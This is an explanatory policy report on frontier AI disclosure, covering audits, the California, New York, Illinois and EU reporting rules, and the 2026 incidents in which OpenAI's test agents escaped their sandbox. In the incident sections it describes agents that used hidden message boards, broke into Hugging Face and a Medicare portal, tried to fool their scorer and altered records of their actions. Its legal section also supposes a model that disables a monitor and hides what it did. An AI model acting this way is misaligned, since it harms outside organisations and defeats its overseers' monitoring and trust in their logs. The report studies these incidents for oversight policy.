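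In January 2026, AVERI, the institute that tested a Google model in a secure enclave, proposed four assurance levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a company's conduct continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

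OpenAI's short, narrow pilots seem closest to AVERI's first level. METR's work at Anthropic goes further because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. No current arrangement comes near the highest level, because the assessors depend on the company's own records. To rule out a hidden training run, they would need independent evidence of what the company's computers were doing, of the kind that Plan A's proposed datacentre monitoring would provide.

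Anthropic is developing its own three tiers of outside evaluators, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the third, which so far includes only METR, have similar publication rights and access like that of employees. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

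Anthropic links publication rights to access, so the evaluators with the least access also have the least freedom to disclose how little they saw. A first-tier evaluator could find that it lacked the documents to support a company's claim and need the company's permission to tell anyone. There may be a good reason to keep details about biological weapons out of print, but redactions, as in the higher tiers, would do that without a veto over the whole report. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, to which METR staff contributed, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, and a first-tier evaluator could do the same if Anthropic agreed.

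## What the law requires companies to disclose

Outside assessors work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies allow it, but three American states and the European Union now legally require some disclosure. Most of this information goes to officials in confidence, and the public still learns almost nothing about a model before its release.

### From SB 1047 to disclosure

California's legislature first tried to control what developers could release. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut down such a model completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack that killed many people. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

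Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and said smaller models could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they favoured public disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The next month, Anthropic proposed a similar approach in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they followed it and issue a system card with each model. Anthropic argued that better testing standards might take years to develop and that rigid rules would soon be out of date. It also argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they had made voluntarily. The proposal did not require companies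 to report incidents or describe models they kept for their own use.

California's next law, SB 53, included both. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. Under SB 53, a company doesn't need approval to release a model, but it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and follow its own framework. To reduce opposition, the bill's supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

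New York's legislators made similar concessions. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban. Legislators had already removed compulsory audits from an earlier draft, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But they won a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to give companies 15 days, as California does, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the two sides settled on 72 hours.

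Illinois brought audits back in 2026. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but both it and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports. The companies had less to fear from this bill because its auditors check whether a company has followed the law and cannot stop it from releasing a model.

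### The four sets of rules

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat almost word for word the definitions in California's law, which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

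A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with it, as CSET explains. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the act.

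| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for large ones | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments at release | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
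| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Same | Same | Full framework, full model report and incident reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
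| Internal use | Risk summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Same as New York | Framework covers models in development and in use, with light tests throughout |
| Audits | None | None | Every year | No audit of compliance, but outside evaluators test many models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
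| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

In December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force. The incident-reporting section of the Illinois law has no start date of its own, but Carahsoft, a technology distributor, lists it as effective from 1 January 2027, a year before the first audits.

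The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, whereas 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. In all three states, the penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report a serious incident, but would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

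### One model, from training to release

Suppose a large American developer trains a new model in 2028, when all these rules should apply. Its staff use the model for three months before the company sells it in the United States and Europe.

European officials are the first to hear of the model, because the AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10²⁵ operations. The developer's safety framework must also estimate when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. This forecast would give officials some of the early warning that Kokotajlo and Ball wanted the public to have. The American states require no forecast. People outside government can read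 only the company's general framework, which need not mention the new model.

A company does not have to announce that its employees have begun using a model. The state laws count a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, and they exclude access given to outsiders mainly for evaluation. The company must still follow whatever its framework prescribes for deciding whether to use a model extensively internally.

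The states learn about the model in the next summary of internal-use risk, which may be up to three months away. If the company filed its last summary the day before employees got access, the next one would arrive around the time of the release. With quarterly filing, there would have been only about a 46% chance of a filing date in the six weeks before Claude Mythos Preview's announcement. The public does not see the summary, because each state exempts it from its public records law.

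Now suppose that in the second month the model switches off a monitor and hides what it did. The company has to decide whether this was a "critical safety incident", which the states define in four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of the model causes death or injury
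- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last could apply here. If the company concludes that it does, it must report to Illinois and New York within 72 hours of having good reason to believe so, and to California within 15 days of the discovery. If the company considers the deception too minor to change the risk of a catastrophe, it doesn't legally have to tell any state. Even if the company reports it, the public would have to wait for the states' annual reports, which combine and anonymise incidents. California's next report after an incident in February 2028 would be due in January 2029.

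The definition leaves out some events that outsiders would want to know about. Stealing a model's weights would not qualify if nobody was hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify only if it met the test for deception. The EU code is stricter about theft. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives five days as the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured.

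When a company releases a model, it must publish a document that lists basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve this purpose. The company may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. This resembles the flag that Redwood Research wanted for important omissions. The AI Office gets more than the public does, because the company must send it a full report on the model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on sale, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

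The state laws do not require a company to disclose in the document that its employees had already used the model for three months, what they used it for, or how it behaved. A careful reader might find this in a system card if the company volunteered it, as Anthropic did for Mythos.

The Illinois auditor would later check the company's compliance. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact their copy too. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, apart from a fee that does not depend on the result. It is unclear whether this rule would bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

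If the developer permanently kept the model for its own use, none of the state laws would require it to publish a document about the model. Even the EU might not be entitled to information, because a recital in the AI Act exempts models used purely for internal processes, provided that no product or service for others depends on them and they do not affect people's rights. Anthropic voluntarily published test results for its unreleased Model 2.

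### What belongs in an internal-use report

The quarterly summaries are the only regular information the states receive about such models, but the laws specify little about their contents beyond requiring them to cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that does few assessments therefore has little to report, as long as it has followed its own framework.

In their IAPS guide, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single reporting format intended to satisfy California, New York and the EU. It should also work in Illinois, which uses almost the same wording as California. They want a new report whenever a company internally deploys a model that is substantially more capable or riskier than its predecessors. If the company sent this report to regulators immediately, the regulators would not have to wait for the next quarterly filing. The report can generally focus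 on the most capable or riskiest internal model, which limits the work involved. A company would have to choose that model carefully, because a weaker model with permission to change security software might be more dangerous than the strongest one.

The guide distinguishes threats from the model itself from threats from insiders. It also identifies three risk factors, and a harmful outcome requires all three and at least one of the threats. An employee who wants to sell a model's weights and knows a buyer still can't sell them unless he can copy them. The company would report indicators for each of the six combinations of threat and risk factor.

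Useful evidence about the model might include how often it evades monitors in tests, whether it has pursued goals that nobody gave it, and which systems it can change without approval. Evidence about insiders might include how many employees can copy the weights or use the model without its normal safeguards.

The guide reserves the insider indicators mainly for regulators, which is sensible because details of who can access the weights would help a thief decide whom to bribe. But evidence about the model's behaviour could go into a public summary. This makes the guide more open than the state laws, which keep the entire filing confidential. A company could still publish the part of its report about the model without breaking any of these laws.

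Maheshwari and colleagues also want the company to argue that the model is safe to deploy. The report they propose is therefore partly a safety case, with the bias that Redwood Research feared. A regulator who found the argument weak might ask questions, but none of the state laws would allow it to order the company to stop using the model.

### False statements and whistleblowers

All three states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misrepresent whether they comply with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

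This exemption would cover many honest mistakes. If a company made a public statement about catastrophic risk that proved as mistaken as Anthropic's first answer to METR about chains of thought, it would have a good defence as long as it had looked into the matter first. Its position would be weaker if it had not, especially if checking would have taken only a few hours. The rule gives companies some reason to check before they publish reassurances, though they can also avoid the risk by making vaguer statements.

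Anthropic recommended a ban on false statements partly to protect employees, who are the people most likely to recognise a lie. With the ban in place, an employee who reports a lie would be reporting a violation of law and could rely on existing whistleblower protections.

California went further and specifically protected some employees who report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports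 with officers and directors each quarter.

These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training and notices a hidden fault might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a violation, but it may not help if the fault is dangerous but legal. Neither law clearly protects someone who gives the information to a newspaper.

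Illinois's AI law copies California's reporting rights and anonymous channel, and also lets employees report to the state's emergency management agency. It does not include California's rule on the burden of proof. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general law. Employees in the EU can rely on a 2019 directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law.

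### Enforcement so far

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not applied. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. No penalty is publicly known to have followed.

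The dispute exposes a weakness in holding companies to promises they wrote themselves. The more precise a company's framework is, the easier it is to accuse the company of breaking it. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog that finds a violation has to persuade the state to act. The New York and Illinois laws also rule out private lawsuits.

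The states have not yet had to publish anything about incidents. California's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. An empty first report from California could mean that companies had no serious incidents, or that they decided none of their incidents met the narrow definition.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover companies' replies, so outsiders may not learn what an investigation has found unless it ends in a fine or a recall.

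### Who reads the reports

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Illinois also chose its emergency management agency. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Large developers will pay for the work in New York and Illinois, but California's law charges no such fee, so its office must compete with other state programmes for money.

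If five large developers each file four internal-use summaries a year, a state receives 20, and one knowledgeable person could read them all. Checking their accuracy would take far more work. METR's study of research automation at Anthropic alone took roughly half a year of one person's time. To study five companies that thoroughly every quarter, a state would need about ten full-time specialists, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

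Government staff would also need the right to see the evidence behind companies' summaries. California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the full assessments. New York's office is better placed because it can write rules requiring additional reports, and the RAISE Act specifically suggests requiring more information after an incident. The New York office can also send companies' internal-use summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 provides for sharing incident reports and employees' complaints but does not mention sharing the summaries.

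The EU has the broadest powers and the most staff. The Commission has said its AI Office employs more than 125 people, although many of them do other work, such as supporting research and innovation. The EU's main difficulty may be distance, since most frontier developers do their research in the United States.

For now, the states can probably notice a missing report or an obvious contradiction between two documents. They are much less likely to find a mistake that the company itself has missed, such as letting a grader see a model's chain of thought.

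### Federal pre-emption

The state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). By April 2026 the White House had also called for federal law to override state rules on AI development, and DWT thought the laws in California and New York could be prime targets.

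An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The administration would have to convince a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a federal law that overrides it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The executive order did not deter legislators in Illinois, who passed their law after it was issued. Companies could also raise constitutional objections, as xAI did against California's law on training data.

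The state laws also allow for a more cooperative federal role. Each state can designate a federal standard for reporting incidents that is at least as strict as its own, and a company can follow that standard instead. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required equivalent independent audits. Companies would avoid reporting the same incident to several governments, and officials would lose little information.

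Outright pre-emption would reduce what officials know more than what the public knows. Many companies published frameworks and system cards before any law required it, and some would probably continue. Companies would have much less reason to keep sending state officials confidential summaries about internal models, and employees in California and Illinois could lose the protections those states wrote specifically for AI safety staff.

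## What came out after the 2026 security incidents

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting a break-in by one of their AI agents was currently voluntary, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Several such break-ins were already public. In one case the victim spoke first, and in others the company or the press did. How much the public learned, and how soon, depended heavily on who spoke first.

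### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of them had impossible tasks. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

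Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents that left more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. It suggested that someone had either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules or used a model with downloadable weights. In fact, the intrusion came from a test inside OpenAI, which outsiders had little reason to suspect because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the main model.

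OpenAI did not suspect itself either when, according to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried that the intruders had reached its data. Two days later, an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, and the two companies needed each other's records to explain the attack.

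OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In the analysis, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

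| Date | Source | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in, but nobody knew whose |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own, and were taking a hacking test |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The main model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release, and agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | Agents had been using hidden message boards since May |
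| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | The number of agents, their probable motive, and their attempts to alter the records of their actions |

### Where the accounts differ

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first said that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the permitted way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the scorer.

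The difference matters for prevention because storing answers more securely would help against agents trying to steal them, but not against agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive whatever checks their work. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, which is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, largely agrees with the outside account. It adds that OpenAI's version of the test never checked how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

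The two reports of 26 August also seem to conflict about tampering. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use logs other than these transcripts. The investigators could not resolve this because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The alterations they found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

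Some of OpenAI's early statements were accurate but left a better impression than the full story did. On 21 July it said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert that led to the discovery came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and according to the technical report, staff had investigated two earlier alerts without recognising the danger. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was true, but it covered only Hugging Face. A month later, readers learned that a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

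Hugging Face's later post-mortem supported OpenAI's claim that the agents had no malicious aim. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own assurance because Hugging Face, as the victim, had no obvious reason to excuse OpenAI.

### What the investigators could check

OpenAI limited the outside investigators to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the earlier misbehaviour in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. They also could not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

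The investigators spent six days on site over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, so the sample could not show how many agents had stayed out of the attack. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

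The investigators then tested whether this set was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. To hide an agent, a company would have had to remove both its transcript and its messages. This makes the count of agents much more reliable than a figure OpenAI simply supplied.

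The investigators' findings about the agents' reasoning are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. That model had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to print only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report contained more than 100. The investigators stated at the top that, apart from the redactions they noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting choices. They stand by their conclusions,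 but a reader can't tell how much this worry softened the wording.

The Decoder reports that METR had called for a deeper inquiry to trace such misbehaviour back to the training that caused it, and accepted that this could take months. OpenAI did this work itself. It found that, during one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and were sometimes rewarded for it. This may be the most useful finding for other developers, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

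### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had been researching medical spending and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the 18 June date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), though it was already the morning of 19 June in Australia.

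Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, heard about the intrusion 84 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency's inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 35 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. The incident was public by 24 September, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

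OpenAI therefore did not know for about 55 of the 84 days, and for the other 29 it knew but had not told the agency. Even a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have left a delay of 58 days. Better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter deadline, though the 29 days are harder to excuse. During those 29 days, on 26 August, OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also met Sam Altman about a week before the government was formally told, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

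In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to Australian legislators and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report incidents and would create a regulator that could penalise them. The government will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to look for incidents as well as to admit them.

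The government was less open about its own part. It published the recommendations but withheld the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The emails became public on 23 November only because Senator Fatima Payman had requested them. In them, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Governments, like companies, prefer to choose when bad news comes out, so a law that sends reports only to officials would not guarantee that the public hears of them.

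### How long outsiders waited

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest test took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident in a May test of its Gemini model.

| Incident | Date | Who heard, and when | Delay | Who brought it to light | What prompted disclosure |
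|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | From 11 July | The public, 16 July | 5 days | Hugging Face | The victim detected the attack |
| OpenAI's responsibility for that attack | From 11 July | Hugging Face, 20 July, and the public, 21 July | 9 and 10 days | OpenAI, with help from Hugging Face | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| First hidden message board in OpenAI's training | 12 May | The public, 5 August | 85 days | OpenAI | The investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
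| Medicare portal | 18 June | Services Australia, 10 September, and the public by 24 September | 84 days, and up to 98 | OpenAI | A review of past runs |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | The public, 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest test | Anthropic | Probably OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google's Gemini test | May | The public, September | 93 to 152 days | The press | A press report |

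The ranges reflect incidents for which only the month is known. Anthropic's motive is inferred from the timing, since a company that had just read about OpenAI's agents would naturally check its own tests.

The only delays shorter than 80 days were for the one attack that the victim detected itself. Hugging Face has security staff and AI tools that search for intruders. After it published its notice on 16 July, OpenAI could still conceal its own role in the attack, but not the attack itself. In the Medicare case, Services Australia learned of the intrusion from the company responsible. Most organisations that an AI agent might enter are probably more like Services Australia than Hugging Face, so the public can't rely on victims to discover and report intrusions.

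### Which earlier warning might have helped

OpenAI could have warned outsiders before the July attack in at least three ways: by publishing capability scores for its internal models, reporting earlier minor incidents, or admitting gaps in its monitoring. Any judgement about how much these warnings would have helped is an inference, because nobody knows how Hugging Face or a regulator would have responded.

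A capability score would probably have helped least. The UK's AI Security Institute had already published tests showing that GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complex hacking operations, and the internal model was of similar size. Hugging Face could not have inferred from a higher score for the internal model that an attack was coming. The danger also depended heavily on the conditions of the test. OpenAI later found that its models attacked systems outside their task over 100 times less often when run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. A capability score measures what a model can do, so it would not have shown that OpenAI was running the model with most safeguards off.

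News of the earlier incidents would have been more useful to Hugging Face. On 26 May, 46 days before the attack, agents in an OpenAI training run found six Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and used some of them to create content on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if OpenAI had reported it, Hugging Face could have searched its site for other exposed credentials and cancelled them. In July, the agents found 14 working credentials in a single public dataset on the site. Cancelling those might only have slowed the agents down, since they were very persistent in finding other routes.

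Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several later signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, six days before the attack, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed testing the next day. Companies normally report a security flaw to the company that can fix the software, and that process worked as intended, but it does not warn others that AI agents are breaking out of their tests.

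The main weakness of incident reporting, as these examples also show, is that companies can report only what they recognise as important. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July problem did not know how significant these findings were. A simple rule might have worked better than judgement, such as requiring a company to report whenever an agent used another organisation's account or system without permission. The events of 26 May would have qualified if OpenAI had known about them, and so would the Medicare intrusion.

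Disclosing monitoring gaps could have helped here. OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought had focused on staff's use of coding agents, not on training and tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has tested that claim, and the company designed parts of the new system with the attack in mind. But if the claim is roughly right, a statement in June that nobody was routinely reading the reasoning of agents in hacking tests would have exposed the most important weakness without revealing any training methods. Hugging Face could have done little with that information, but a regulator or an outside assessor could have asked OpenAI to extend its monitoring before it ran more tests.

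### The incidents that stay hidden

The known cases are a selected sample, because an incident becomes public only if a capable victim detects it, the company searches its records and chooses to disclose what it finds, or a journalist finds out. OpenAI appears in more of these cases than its rivals, perhaps partly because it searched its past runs so widely.

The delays in the table probably also understate the typical delay. An incident from May 2026 that was still secret in December would be missing from the table, even though its delay would already be more than 180 days, longer than any listed. More incidents from 2026 may yet come out, and each will lengthen the average. Victims can't disclose incidents they don't know about. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not investigated the Medicare intrusion because nobody had formally reported a crime.

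## Which disclosures tell outsiders most about safety

Even a complete list of incidents would not show outsiders how a company trains its models or how capable its best one is. Each of the seven approaches, from total research transparency to disclosures after incidents, provides only some of this information.

| Approach | Who learns what | When | How outsiders can check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
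| Total research transparency | Anyone can request nearly all research, but not the weights | While the work is under way | Search the records or run experiments on unfinished models | Rivals and covert projects get new methods |
| Internal model transparency | Rival researchers can use the model, but not see how the developer trained it | When the developer's own staff start using it | Compare the answers that employees and rivals receive | Lagging companies speed up, and more people could misuse the model |
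| Capability announcements | The public hears that a new ability exists | Soon after the company notices it | Hardly at all, unless outsiders can test the model | Rivals learn what is possible |
| Risk reports with outside review | Reviewers see much of the evidence, and the public sees a redacted version | Every three to six months at Anthropic, with reviews weeks later | Reviewers question the company and inspect some of its data | Staff time, and a reason not to look for problems |
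| Embedded assessors | A few people see internal records, and the public reads their findings | During development, with publication weeks or months later | Assessors read the records, but depend on those the company keeps | Possible leaks, and assessors who depend on the company's goodwill |
| Reporting laws | Officials get confidential summaries, and the public gets general documents | Quarterly, at release, and within days of a serious incident | Penalties for false statements, but few American powers to inspect | Paperwork that may reveal little |
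| Disclosures after incidents | Victims and the public learn what went wrong | 5 to about 150 days later in the known cases of 2026 | Compare the company's account with the victim's records | Embarrassment for the company |

Companies and governments already use the last four approaches, which give early information mostly to a few assessors and officials. The public usually gets a shorter version later. Total research transparency would give everyone early access, but it depends on an unlikely treaty. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes sharing models with rivals, which would not require the treaty but would leave most of the public out.

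Several approaches can work together. For example, a law could require a risk report and an embedded assessor could check it. But the result would still depend on which facts the company had to hand over.

### Choosing the facts and the recipients

In June 2025, METR published its views on this question in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* Charnock and colleagues, who cite it, later drew up 15 questions about internal models. They would give priority to four:

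- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards does it use for internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

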